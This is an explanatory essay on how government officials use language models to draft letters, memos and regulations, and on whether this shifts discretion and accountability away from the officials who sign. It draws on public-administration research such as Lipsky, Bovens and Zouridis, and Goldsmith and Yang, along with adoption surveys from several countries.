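# Language-model drafting in government offices and accountable human discretion

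## What officials decide and where language models now draft for them

Language-model drafting is the use of a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write or summarise a text that an official then reviews, edits or signs. Government offices produce a great deal of text, including letters that grant or refuse a benefit, memos to ministers, and regulations. The law usually assigns the decision behind each text to a particular official or body, who signs it. Over the past three years, public employees in many countries have begun to receive first drafts written by language models, or to generate them themselves.

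### One file, from intake to appeal

Suppose a city's by-law says that its hardship fund "may" pay up to three months' rent to a resident in "exceptional need". A tenant applies, and an intake clerk registers the application, confirms the tenant's identity and asks for a missing bank statement. A caseworker then reads forty pages of statements, landlord's letters and medical notes and summarizes them on one page. The caseworker also writes an advice memo recommending two months' rent, because the tenant lost a job through illness and starts a new one in May. The head of the unit reads the memo, perhaps opens the file, and decides. Somebody writes a letter giving the reasons, and the head of the unit signs it. If the answer is no, the tenant can appeal to a tribunal, which will read the letter and the file.

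Real services follow much the same chain. *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, a 2024 Alan Turing Institute study by Straub, Hashem and colleagues, treats each government service that involves a decision as a bundle of tasks, such as analysing documents, confirming identities and judging eligibility.

Some of these tasks leave no choice. If the by-law covers residents only and the tenant lives in the next town, the clerk has to turn the application away. A term like "exceptional need" does leave a choice. One official could pay three months' rent and another could pay nothing, and a tribunal might uphold either decision, provided the official had weighed the relevant facts. Discretion is this freedom to choose among several decisions that the law permits. Legislators often leave it on purpose, since they cannot foresee every tenant's circumstances. The caseworker has already used some of it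 by the time the memo reaches the official who signs. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such workers street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over their cases.

The letter to the tenant decides an individual case. It binds one person, who has good reason to read it closely and can challenge it. The memo advises a superior. It binds nobody and the tenant may never see it, but if the head of the unit nearly always agrees with the memos, they settle the cases in practice. The by-law, which someone also had to draft, is a general rule that sets how much discretion everyone else has. Language models already contribute to individual cases and rules as well as memos: the UK Home Office has tools that summarise asylum interviews for its caseworkers, the US Department of Transportation has planned to draft regulations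 with a model, and the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, wrote ordinances with ChatGPT, as Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) recounts.

### Who has to answer, and why reasons matter

If the tenant thinks the refusal is wrong, somebody should have to answer for it. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the hardship case, the actor is the head of the unit or the city, and the forum is the tribunal. For the memo, the nearest forum is the superior who reads it, and later perhaps an auditor. For the by-law, it could be a court or the city council.

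Bovens's definition requires that an official could face consequences, because without that possibility the official is only volunteering information. He wrote "consequences" where others wrote "sanctions", so that an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone still counts as a forum. Consequences can include a blocked decision or a ruined reputation. He also separated accountability from transparency. An agency that publishes a list of its AI tools is being transparent, which may help a forum later, but nobody has yet had to answer questions about them. Bovens's actors are people or organisations. A language model can produce a paragraph that reads like a justification, but a tribunal cannot discipline a model, so some person or body has to answer for the paragraph.

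Most of this depends on written reasons. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes the actor's first step towards a forum as a "reason-giving requirement". Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, note that administrative law in most democratic systems obliges agencies to give reasons for consequential decisions and communicate them to the people affected. A tribunal can compare the letter with the file to see whether the stated grounds are lawful and fit the facts, even though it cannot know what the head of the unit was thinking. Reasons in a memo let a superior notice an option that the caseworker passed over. Reasons in a rule let a court or a council examine what problem the drafters thought they were solving, and they guide the officials who must later apply words like "exceptional".

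Writing out reasons can also change a decision, because a caseworker who tries to justify a refusal sometimes finds that they cannot and changes the recommendation. A ready-made draft can remove that opportunity to reconsider. The forum's inquiry also assumes that the written reasons are the ones someone acted on, which is less certain when a model has supplied them.

### How a language model produces a draft

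A language model handles text in fragments called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its developers train it on a vast body of text to predict the next token, then train it further to follow instructions and answer in a useful form. To write, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A letter of three hundred words takes roughly four hundred rounds. Recent models often generate lengthy reasoning before the answer, and some can search files or carry out a series of steps, but they still produce text one token at a time.

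Before the model sees an official's request, it usually receives a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. Somebody other than the official normally writes these, and the official may never see them. In the hardship office, they might require that letters stay under one page, that they cite the by-law, and that a missing document counts towards refusal. The last instruction looks routine, but it could lead the office to refuse a tenant help with the rent.

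Retrieval is the step in which software selects the documents or passages a model will be given. The policy manual and the tenant's file may be too long or too expensive to include in full, so a search program scores passages by how closely they match the request and gives the model the highest-scoring ones. If the doctor's note scores too low, the model never receives it. The draft will then probably omit the illness, though it may read just as smoothly.

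Identical requests can also produce different letters. Suppose that after the words "The applicant has not" the model assigns "provided" a probability of 50% and "shown" a probability of 30%. Many systems choose partly at random, in proportion to these probabilities, because always taking the most likely token tends to make prose flat and repetitive. One run might continue "provided a bank statement", which bases the refusal on missing paperwork, while another might continue "shown exceptional need", which bases it on the merits of the case. The tenant would have to fight these two refusals in different ways. An office can reduce the randomness, though small numerical differences in the computation may still change a word here and there. A new version of the model, an edited system prompt or different retrieved passages can also change the draft, even when the official types exactly the same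 thing.

Rystrøm and colleagues contrast language models with older, hand-coded government systems, such as benefit calculators, in which programmers write each rule and an expert can in principle trace it. An agency that uses a general-purpose model typically relies on an outside company to train it, and so cannot fully inspect or control the result. Rystrøm and colleagues also warn that a model's explanation of its output may sound authoritative but fail to reflect the basis of that output.

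Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, makes the constitutional argument in Bowie (2026), *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, that ministers must be able to explain how and why a decision came about, and that this is generally much harder to guarantee with generative AI (models that produce text or images). That seems right, although an office that stores the system prompt, the retrieved passages, the model version and the raw draft can show a tribunal all the model's input and output. The office still cannot show why those inputs led to a particular sentence. The same is partly true of a colleague's draft, but a tribunal can question the colleague.

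### How many officials use these tools, and for what

Use is common and rising, but the 2025 and 2026 surveys covered different people and questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable. In the United States, Gallup polling reported by Makridis in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* found that 43% of public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024 and 17% a year before that. Only 21% used it daily or several times a week. Those figures cover all types of AI. A separate survey on generative AI, which Oliver Giesecke developed at the Hoover Institution, found that one in four public employees used it for work and one in six used it at least weekly.

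Many officials have not yet used generative AI. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes a survey of people about to take courses from InnovateUS, an American training programme for public servants. Of more than 106,000 respondents, 51% had never used generative AI, and 19% of those non-users did not know whether their employer allowed it. People who sign up for training are not a representative sample of officials, so the survey is better evidence of confusion about the rules than of how many officials don't use generative AI.

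Britain has the largest survey, the *Civil Service People Survey 2025*, with answers from 343,961 civil servants in 102 organisations. In the median organisation, 27% of staff thought that AI tools saved them an hour or more a week, and 76% thought it likely that AI would change how they do their job within five years. The share reporting that they saved an hour or more was highest in the science and technology department, at 57%, and lowest in the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions, at 22%. These two departments handle millions of individual cases. Dunlop attributes the low figures to front-line work, much of which consists of appointments and physical tasks, where a writing tool cannot save much time.

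So the tools seem to have spread further, for now, in the work around decisions than in the decisions themselves. *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a survey of 2,067 members of the FDA, the union for senior British public servants. By September 2025, 63% had used AI themselves. Among those who had come across it at work, 75% mentioned processing documents and information, 65% managing meetings and 55% help with writing. Nine in ten described only basic, personal uses. But summarising a file counts as a basic use, and in the hardship case it is the step at which the doctor's note is either kept or left out.

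Japan is running one of the larger trials, of a government system called Gennai. 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足* (2026) reports that 6,439 officials answered the Digital Agency's first survey in August and September 2026, and that the agency estimated an average saving of about 1.83 hours a week per user. AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足* (2026) adds that the trial covers 180,000 officials and that 31.2% of respondents rarely or never used the tool. Some users reported using the saved time to think problems through. A few spent longer on a task than before and were pleased, because they could aim for better work. ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* reports a higher estimate, 26 minutes a day, from a three-month British trial of Microsoft's assistant Copilot with more than 20,000 civil servants. Participants used it to summarise long emails, update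 records and prepare reports. Time saved is a poor guide to who is exercising judgment, since an official may or may not use it to read the file.

Government inventories count AI systems rather than the people who use them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that generative AI uses at eleven US agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI of all kinds, of which just over 1,800 had reached a pilot or full deployment. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the increase in total uses from 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, evidently because it uses a higher count for 2024. Agencies report their own uses, and do so inconsistently. Counting whole agencies is even less precise. IDM's *Agencies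 Slow To Apply AI To Records Work* reports that 87% of Australian government agencies use AI, but one team's use may be enough for an agency to be counted.

The American inventory also labels 445 entries "high-impact", meaning that they serve as the principal basis for an outcome. The previous administration used a wider test, which also covered systems that "significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found that agencies had downgraded 32, more than half of them on the ground that the system was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies can avoid the label for a drafting tool on the same ground. If an official reads and signs the letter, the agency can maintain that the official's judgment was the basis, although that claim is disputed.

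### Approved tools and private accounts

All these figures mix tools that agencies have bought and configured with chatbots that officials open on their own. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) separates the two in a small survey of 130 people working in and around Scotland's public services. Just over half used approved tools at least weekly, and of the 98 who used approved tools at all, 94 named Copilot. But 21% used personal, unapproved tools for work at least occasionally, and even among staff who called their organisation's rules clear, almost one in five did so. One respondent in education said the policy banned anything unapproved, but "everyone does stuff that hasn't been approved". A senior British official, quoted under a pseudonym, told Bowie that many civil servants use ChatGPT on their personal phones.

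Whether an employee uses an approved tool or a private account affects accountability. With an approved tool, the agency can set the system prompt, choose which documents the model can retrieve, and keep a log for an auditor. With a private account it can do none of this. The chatbot company's defaults shape the draft, the record sits in the employee's own account (the Kingsland city manager's free one held 1,974 sessions), and a superior may not know that a model was used. Even a draft from an approved tool can be wrong, and an official's signature does not prove that anyone checked it. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* describes a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who had no AI training and used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The worker pasted in confidential details about the family and did not notice that the chatbot's text understated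 signs of danger to the child.

Otto and Donaghy repeat an older estimate that still circulates in these discussions. In 2024 Straub and colleagues estimated that British central government handles about 143 million complex, repetitive transactions with citizens each year and that 84% of them are "highly automatable". Saving one minute on each transaction would free some 1,200 person-years of work annually. This was a forecast of what might be technically possible, so it cannot show how much work officials have since handed over. The researchers scored services by how routine their tasks are. They had transaction volumes for only 118 of 377 services and estimated the rest, largely from visits to web pages. Routine tasks are mostly those where the law leaves officials the least choice, so even an accurate forecast would show little about discretion.

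People disagree about where the judgment lies once a model's draft reaches the head of the unit. Some scholars hold that it moves to the system designers, meaning anyone who sets how a drafting system behaves: the model's developer, the vendor, the agency's technical staff and those who write its instructions and templates. Others hold that officials remain in charge, because they can reject or rewrite a draft, they sign it, and a forum can still call them to explain it. A more pessimistic argument, called gradual disempowerment, is that although any single handover may be harmless, a great many of them across every office would leave people without real influence over their own institutions. These positions rest partly on different values and partly on factual claims that researchers can test, such as how often reviewers catch a bad draft and who has answered for automated decisions that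 went wrong.

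## The view that discretion moves from officials to system designers

The idea that software can take over an official's judgment is older than language models. It builds on *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), a book about offices that had hardly any software. Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers make much of the public policy they appear only to carry out. Ideally they would respond to each person individually, but their caseloads are too large, so they develop routines for sorting people into types and treat each type in much the same way. A caseworker at the hardship fund who routinely refuses applications without a bank statement has in effect made a rule that the council never passed. If every caseworker does the same, that rule is the city's policy, even if it isn't in the by-law.

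Adding rules doesn't necessarily reduce discretion. The regulations of most American welfare departments were encyclopedic and constantly changing, so staff could follow only the basics and had to choose which of the rest to enforce. Police officers could not arrest everyone they saw breaking a law. Lipsky also thought that some discretion should stay, because nobody can write instructions for every confrontation in the street, and because people want a judge or a teacher to notice what is unusual about the person in front of them. He expected discretion to last as long as the tasks remained complex, and wrote that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". He allowed that some work, such as traffic duty, involves little discretion.

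### Student grants and speeding fines

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued that street-level bureaucrats had vanished from some large Dutch agencies. They followed two agencies through several decades of computerisation.

Officials at one agency that paid student grants used to judge for themselves whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough, and how much to pay. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were doing. They also gave some women less than men, reasoning that a woman could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education.

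Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first only to store information and print the decisions. But a printed template needs fixed categories of decision, and those categories need a standard way of assessing applications, which settles in advance which facts the office will collect. So each step the agency automated forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision, and the official, though still formally responsible, in practice mostly pressed a button to accept or reject it.

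Bovens and Zouridis called the result a screen-level bureaucracy, an office in which officials handle cases through software that structures their choices. A new Student Finance Act confirmed the change in 1986 by setting out the assessment in great detail. From then on, staff typed in the students' forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. In the 1990s students began to enter their own data, and the typing jobs started to disappear too. The agency was becoming a system-level bureaucracy, in which software decides routine cases and discretion lies with the people who design it.

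The same change happened faster with speeding fines. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could choose between a warning and a ticket. If the driver didn't pay, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could consider why the driver had been in a hurry. In 1990 parliament moved these offences from criminal to administrative law. Cameras now photographed number plates, and a central collection agency's computer sent out the fines. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit cost a fixed amount, whatever the circumstances. The new law also ended prosecutors' power to reduce a fine if a driver proved that a road sign was missing.

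### Designers as unseen legislators

Bovens and Zouridis saw many advantages in this shift. For example, a computer cannot look out of the window to see who has come by car, so that observation cannot influence its decision. They cited research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems (programs that apply coded rules to a case) fully supported the decision-making.

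But designers had to turn the statute into a program, and statutes contain vague terms. The designers of the grants system, for example, had to interpret the rules on students' travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected the interpretation they programmed. Designers also decided which databases to connect. If the grants system takes a parent's income from the tax office, sharing one definition of income is efficient for both, and changing that definition can change who gets a grant.

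When a system designer misreads the law, every file is wrong on the same day, whereas a caseworker's misreading affects one file, or a few hundred over a career. Countries such as the Netherlands had spent a century building controls on individual decisions, including a superior's signature, internal objections and appeals to a court. These controls did not fit the designers' power, because they all start from a single case and the designers were writing general rules. Bovens and Zouridis therefore described the building and linking of these systems as "a form of legislation", and treated it as a problem of political control more than of legality. Parliament had approved the budgets and the amendments, but never openly debated whether it wanted the change.

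They also worried about rigidity, since a program with no field for an unusual circumstance will ignore it. Their remedies for this included hardship clauses and a guarantee that a member of staff would look at a case on request. To check the designers' power, they proposed that parliament review how an agency translates law into software, perhaps with help from the national audit office. They also proposed that agencies publish their decision trees online, so that citizens could check them and go to court. Publication is probably the strongest of these remedies, but it is possible only when the system uses a decision tree.

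Later users of the theory sometimes forget its limits. Bovens and Zouridis confined it to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of similar cases. They expected it to hold mainly where the law has an if/then structure, and much less where the law only names the interests that an official must weigh. The hardship fund's "exceptional need" is a term of the second kind, so in 2002 they would probably have expected a caseworker to keep interpreting it.

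### What later research added and corrected

Bovens and Zouridis returned to the subject eighteen years later with van Eck. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reported that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and settled about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns filed each year. The designers' freedom had, if anything, grown. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers worked in a separate building and proposed their own improvements. Data analysts had also become influential, because their risk profiles could help determine which tax returns went to inspectors, who might still have discretion but only over the files the software sent them.

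They also reported a finding that doesn't fit the original theory. In 2007, Jorna and Wagenaar studied two Dutch cases and concluded that discretion had not shifted at all. Officials still interpreted rules, for instance when they decided how to enter a messy set of facts into a form. But work instructions and management reports had replaced the personal contact through which lawyers, policy staff and managers used to learn about those interpretations, so nobody above the officials could see how they used their discretion. Other researchers found that inspectors behaved strategically to protect their discretion after new software arrived.

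Young, Bullock and Lecy coined the term "artificial discretion" in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* for AI that supports or automates official judgment. In a follow-up that compared health insurance auditing with policing, Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) found that the effect of AI on discretion is "nonlinear and nonmonotonic", meaning that it does not simply rise or fall as an office moves from street-level to system-level. They still thought that AI might speed up that move, even in organisations that had resisted it.

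De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, believed theirs was the first study to test whether automation makes front-line workers feel that they have less discretion. They surveyed 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. Automation was associated with a weaker sense of discretion. It was also associated with stricter, more rule-bound enforcement, as they had predicted, and with more attention to the opinions of colleagues and others, where they had predicted less. The weaker sense of discretion did not explain either change in behaviour, so they concluded that they had found no evidence for the "curtailment thesis", the claim that automation changes how officials apply policy by shrinking their discretion.

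That conclusion is less damaging than it sounds. The inspectors did feel more constrained, and a survey of inspectors cannot show whether their discretion moved to designers. The paper is more useful for a distinction that de Boer and Raaphorst took from earlier work, between the discretion the law grants, the discretion officials use, and the discretion they think they have. The Dutch grants official of 1983 had a lot of discretion under the law but used almost none of it.

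Software can also give front-line staff more room for discretion. *Opportunities and challenges of digitized discretionary practices*, a study of a Norwegian district court and a tax office, started from earlier research that had found both effects but had not explained why. Lipsky had already described how schools brought in programmed learning materials to free teachers for more intensive work with some pupils, though the schools later had second thoughts because pupils were getting less feedback from their teachers. In *Digital discretion*, a review of 44 articles, Busch and Henriksen suggested that digital tools can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public services while weakening professional and relational ones. For example, an applicant might get a more equal decision, but from someone who knows less about them.

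### When the system writes prose

All of this research began with systems that apply rules someone has written. Suppose the hardship fund had bought such a system in 2002. Its designers would have had to define "exceptional need", perhaps as two months of unpaid rent and savings below €1,000. The definition is crude, but a tenant's lawyer could ask to see it and argue in court that the by-law doesn't support it. This is roughly what happened with the students' travel expenses.

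Given the by-law and the file, a language model will write a fluent paragraph on whether the need is exceptional, even if nobody at the city, the vendor or the developer has considered what the term should mean. A drafting tool can therefore be used where Bovens and Zouridis thought automation would be hardest, in decisions where the law requires weighing. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* about agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. They argue that agents unavoidably make "discretionary micro-decisions" about which information to include and how to present it.

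Some of what steers the draft is written down in the system prompt and templates. An agency could publish these, so the old remedy would work for them. The rest is tendencies that the model acquired in training. For example, it might recommend less money for someone whose arrears came from credit card debt than for someone whose arrears came from illness, as if debt showed a lack of care and illness were a misfortune. No line of the program contains that tendency, so the only practical way to find it is to run a few hundred files through the system, change the cause of the arrears from illness to debt, and count how often the recommendation changes. Someone has to suspect the tendency before they can design the test, and they may have to repeat the test for each new version of the model.

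Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) write in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* that earlier waves of digitisation made bureaucracies easier to understand from outside by standardising data and decision procedures, and that models nobody can fully explain may reverse this. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because old code can also be unreadable in practice. Zouridis and colleagues found the decision rules in the child benefit and tax systems "virtually untraceable". The programs had grown by additions over many years, and even IT experts could not isolate the rules. Still, a person once wrote each of those rules, and a court can order an agency to reconstruct what it did.

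Human tendencies are not written down either. No regulation required that women get less because they could sew. In this respect a drafting model is more like one of Lipsky's caseworkers than the traffic-fine computer. *AI and bureaucratic discretion* (Vredenburgh, 2023) argues that AI systems in public administration often resemble street-level bureaucrats, specifically indifferent ones. Vredenburgh is concerned about uniformity. An office with forty caseworkers has some who are strict, some who are soft-hearted and a few who know a lot about illness, so a tenant who is unlucky the first time may do better with someone else on review. If all forty start from drafts by the same model, the tenant may meet the same disposition every time.

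An older criticism of algorithms seems to apply less to language models. *Street-Level Algorithms* argues that a human official adjusts the criteria while considering a new kind of case, whereas an algorithm can at best adjust them after making a wrong decision. A current model can take account of a circumstance nobody foresaw, as long as that circumstance is in the material it receives. This makes its drafts less rigid than a decision tree's output, and also gives the model more to decide.

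When a city gives its caseworkers a drafting tool, no law or job title changes, and a tenant still gets a letter signed by the same caseworker. By contrast, the Dutch government passed a law to take speeding fines away from police and prosecutors, and any driver could tell that a machine had sent the fine. The closest precedent for the drafting tool is the grants office of the early 1980s, where officials were formally responsible for decisions that the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis suspected that such a halfway arrangement might be the worst of the three types of office. Groothuis and Svensson had found most errors where the expert system gave only partial support, because civil servants relied on it too heavily.

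Public registers of AI systems may not reveal the change either. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in the Canadian government's register and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The register names developers and describes technical capabilities, but leaves unclear how much discretion staff exercise and what training they need. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) argues that the digital systems American federal agencies require their officials to use shape both how officials work through a decision and the administrative record that a court later relies on. A judge looking for signs of the designer's influence may therefore be relying on a record that the designer's choices helped to produce.

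### Whether discretion moves, shrinks or only becomes harder to see

The two Dutch cases support different conclusions. In the grants case, designers chose an interpretation of the travel rules that the law had left open, so discretion moved to them. In the traffic case, parliament fixed the fines and abolished the exceptions, which removed most of the discretion over individual fines. Neither the designers of the fines system nor the prosecutor could decide that a missing road sign mattered. Jorna and Wagenaar's officials still exercised discretion, but out of sight. Moving discretion to designers is therefore one of several possible results of automating an office, and the result depends on how much the law leaves open and who fills the gap.

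Managers may hold the discretion that this view assigns to system designers. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* criticises Lipsky for neglecting the considerable discretion of managers, and much the same criticism applies to a theory in which programmers inherit all the discretion. Zouridis and colleagues concede that a minister or a senior manager still has to approve each new application. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) argues that AI redistributes discretion across several levels of an institution and can strengthen managers' oversight of their staff. If the head of the hardship unit orders the instruction that missing documents count towards refusal, and a technician only types it in, the power has moved up the hierarchy. That is a much more familiar problem, and the head of the unit is already answerable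 for it.

With language models, a caseworker may stop exercising a judgment without any designer taking it up, so that nobody exercises it. The original theory had no reason to consider this possibility. The person who writes the system prompt closely resembles Bovens and Zouridis's unseen legislator, but the company that trained the model does not, at least for most of the judgments that matter here. The company influenced how the model weighs debt against illness, but probably without intending to or considering anyone's rent. Rystrøm and colleagues warn of power shifting from human decision makers to "unsteerable, opaque systems", which is different from saying that it shifts to designers. A judgment that nobody exercises seems worse for accountability than one transferred to a designer, because a forum can at least summon the designer and ask why.

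The law still grants discretion to the same officials, so the view is best read as a claim about who uses it. An agency could test that claim. Suppose ten caseworkers decide the same hundred hardship files without a drafting tool, and their approval rates range from 40% to 70%. Comparable groups of caseworkers then decide the files with the tool under two system prompts, only one of which says that a missing document counts towards refusal. If the rates still range from 40% to 70% under both prompts, with about the same average, the caseworkers are still deciding and the view is wrong about that office. If the rates cluster around 55% under one prompt and 45% under the other, whoever chose the prompt is making policy. If they cluster at the same level under both prompts, the caseworkers have lost influence but the prompt's author has not gained any, and the agency would have to change the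 model, the templates or the retrieval settings to find out what is determining the result.

The hundred files in the test should be ones where a tribunal would uphold either answer. Otherwise, the range could narrow just because the tool stops caseworkers from making legal mistakes, and nobody has discretion to break the law. The agency would have to compare the letters as well as the outcomes, because approval rates can stay the same while the stated reasons change, and those reasons matter a great deal to a tenant who wants to appeal.

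## The view that drafting tools leave officials in charge

Officials were signing texts they hadn't written long before language models existed. The head of the hardship unit relied on a caseworker's summary and memo, and the law still treated the decision as the head's own. People who think officials remain in charge see a drafting model as one more subordinate. Some go further and argue that officials with these tools will use their judgment more and use it better.

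### The model as a junior employee

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the American organisation Governing for Impact, suggests that agencies base their rules for using models on how they already supervise junior employees. He is writing about federal rulemaking, in which staff read legal literature, draft long explanations and reply to public comments, sometimes thousands of them. Models can help with all of this. They are good at explaining concepts that many people have written about, setting out competing views and looking for weaknesses in a proposal.

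Language models' faults come from the same qualities that make them useful. A model produces plausible text, which can sound just as confident when it is wrong. The model may get a specific fact wrong if nobody has supplied it. It also tends to follow instructions, so an official who asks for reasons to refuse will probably get some, however weak. Over a long conversation, it may treat an official's assumption as established fact. Ascher warns that descriptions like these can quickly become outdated.

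He concludes that an office should generate only as many drafts as its staff can properly review. If the hardship unit can check thirty letters a day, it shouldn't generate two hundred. Review should be stricter where a mistake would do more harm. Reviewers should see the prompts along with the draft, since a leading prompt can explain a one-sided answer, and they should consider asking the model the same question more than once to see whether the answers agree.

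Ascher's strictest rule is that agencies should not use output that takes about as much work to verify as the analysis itself would have taken. A lawyer can check a model's conclusion that a regulation fits one court case, but checking that the regulation fits all relevant precedent is much harder.

That rule excludes more uses than it seems to. Suppose the caseworker needs forty minutes to read the tenant's file and fifteen to write the summary. A model writes the summary in seconds, and looking up each statement in the file takes ten minutes. This check would catch a wrong date or an invented debt, but not a missing doctor's note, because the summary doesn't mention it. To be sure of noticing the omission, the caseworker still has to spend forty minutes reading the file. So the office could use the model to write the letter after someone who has read the file has made the decision, but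 probably not to write the summary. Yet processing documents was the most common use in the FDA union's survey.

Ascher has a similar doubt about summaries of public comments. He suggests testing a model on past rulemakings and comparing the results with the agency's own analysis, or checking its summaries against a sample of comments that staff consider significant. Tests like these would give the city an error rate, perhaps one dropped medical note in every fifty files, but would not show whether the tool had dropped a note from this tenant's file.

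A junior caseworker also differs from a model in ways that matter to a supervisor. The supervisor can ask what a memo left out, and a caseworker who has read the file can answer. A model will also answer, but its answer may not reflect how it wrote the draft. Over several months, the supervisor learns that one caseworker is careless with dates and another is good with medical evidence. A model's typical mistakes may change whenever the vendor releases a new version. A caseworker could also lose a promotion over a bad mistake. Ascher concedes much of this, writing that models lack "subjective judgment, understanding of context, and professional accountability". At an event that Government Executive (2025) covered, one speaker said that a "human in the loop" was "really, really weak sauce" for some tasks.

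The comparison also assumes that the caseworker has read the file. In the old office, the caseworker read all forty pages. If the caseworker now checks only a model's summary, perhaps nobody reads the full file, and then neither the caseworker nor the supervising head of the unit can say what the summary left out.

Supporters of the view have answers to some of these objections. The supervisor's career was always partly at stake, and it still is. An office can correct a model by changing its instructions, and the change affects every later draft, whereas a junior who has learned the job may leave. This works only if the head of the unit can get the instructions changed, which may not be possible with a vendor's product. Ascher accepts that officials may rubber-stamp drafts, become complacent or lose analytical skill, but replies that every hierarchy already runs these risks to some degree,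 so they are at least familiar.

Familiar risks can still be serious. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) describes a change at the US Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews the decisions of immigration judges. Panels of three members, or the full Board, used to decide all asylum appeals. In 2002 the Attorney General let single members decide most of them, often without writing an opinion. By fiscal year 2005 single members were issuing about 16,000 decisions a year and panels about 1,100. The Board kept its power to overturn decisions, but the share of asylum appeals that succeeded fell from 37% in 2001 to 11% in 2005. The Board's outlook may also have changed, so the lighter procedure may not explain the whole fall. But success rates dropped as soon as the procedure changed, for applicants with and without lawyers.

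Supporters of the comparison don't defend every use of it. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, proposed giving a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal to repeal a regulation. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis describe an agency that does this as abdicating its duties to deliberate and explain. They also point out that an opinionated employee can still change their mind, while a prompt may leave a model unable to challenge its own premises.

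### More judgment and a better record

Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis who teaches at Harvard, thinks AI can give front-line staff more discretion and make them more accountable. *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2024) starts from an old trade-off. A government that binds its staff with rules can check what they do, but the staff lose the freedom to solve obvious problems. If it gives them that freedom, it can't easily tell whether they treat similar people alike. Goldsmith and Yang draw this trade-off as a curve and argue that AI could push the whole curve outward. They call Bovens and Zouridis's fear that automation would diminish human discretion "understandable but imprecise".

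Better information would give staff more discretion. Goldsmith told Harvard Kennedy School in 2026 that a traffic engineer could look up pedestrian counts and crash data and adjust a walk signal, instead of waiting months for a procedural revision. Staff would also be more accountable, because the system keeps a record. A supervisor who used to review a small sample of inspections could compare all of them, and might notice that one inspector gives warnings where colleagues give fines. At the hardship fund, a caseworker could see how the office had treated similar tenants, and the unit head could see which caseworkers departed from that practice.

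The evidence for this view comes mostly from older kinds of software. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang's later paper, describes a Spanish system that flags possible irregularities in public contracts, which inspectors can override. In Danish job centres, software scored each client's risk of long-term unemployment, and caseworkers discussed borderline cases together before accepting or rejecting its suggestions. In two Swedish municipalities, software suggested decisions on social assistance, but caseworkers made the final decisions. Those in Malmö used the time saved for more follow-up meetings.

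Officials seem to have stayed in charge in these cases, but none of the systems wrote the official's reasons. In Denmark, caseworkers had to turn a risk score into a reason for offering one client a training course and another a job interview. A drafting model supplies the reason along with the recommendation, so it may remove the step at which the caseworkers used their judgment. Goldsmith and Yang present their framework as conceptual and leave its main hypotheses for others to test.

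A log can show who approved a letter, when, and how much of the draft they changed, but not how carefully they considered the case. If a caseworker approved a draft unchanged after two minutes, the case may have been simple or the caseworker may not have read the file. Close monitoring can also narrow judgment. In a Brazilian police force whose commanders followed patrols on a dashboard, officers said they had begun to emphasise what it measured, such as patrol frequency. Goldsmith replies that oversight must not become surveillance and that cities need clear limits on monitoring. Those limits would have to work in practice, because caseworkers who expect to be questioned about every change to a draft will probably make fewer changes.

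Even so, an imperfect record can be better than none. Ramji-Nogales and her colleagues could not compare individual members of the Board of Immigration Appeals because its statistics did not show who decided each case.

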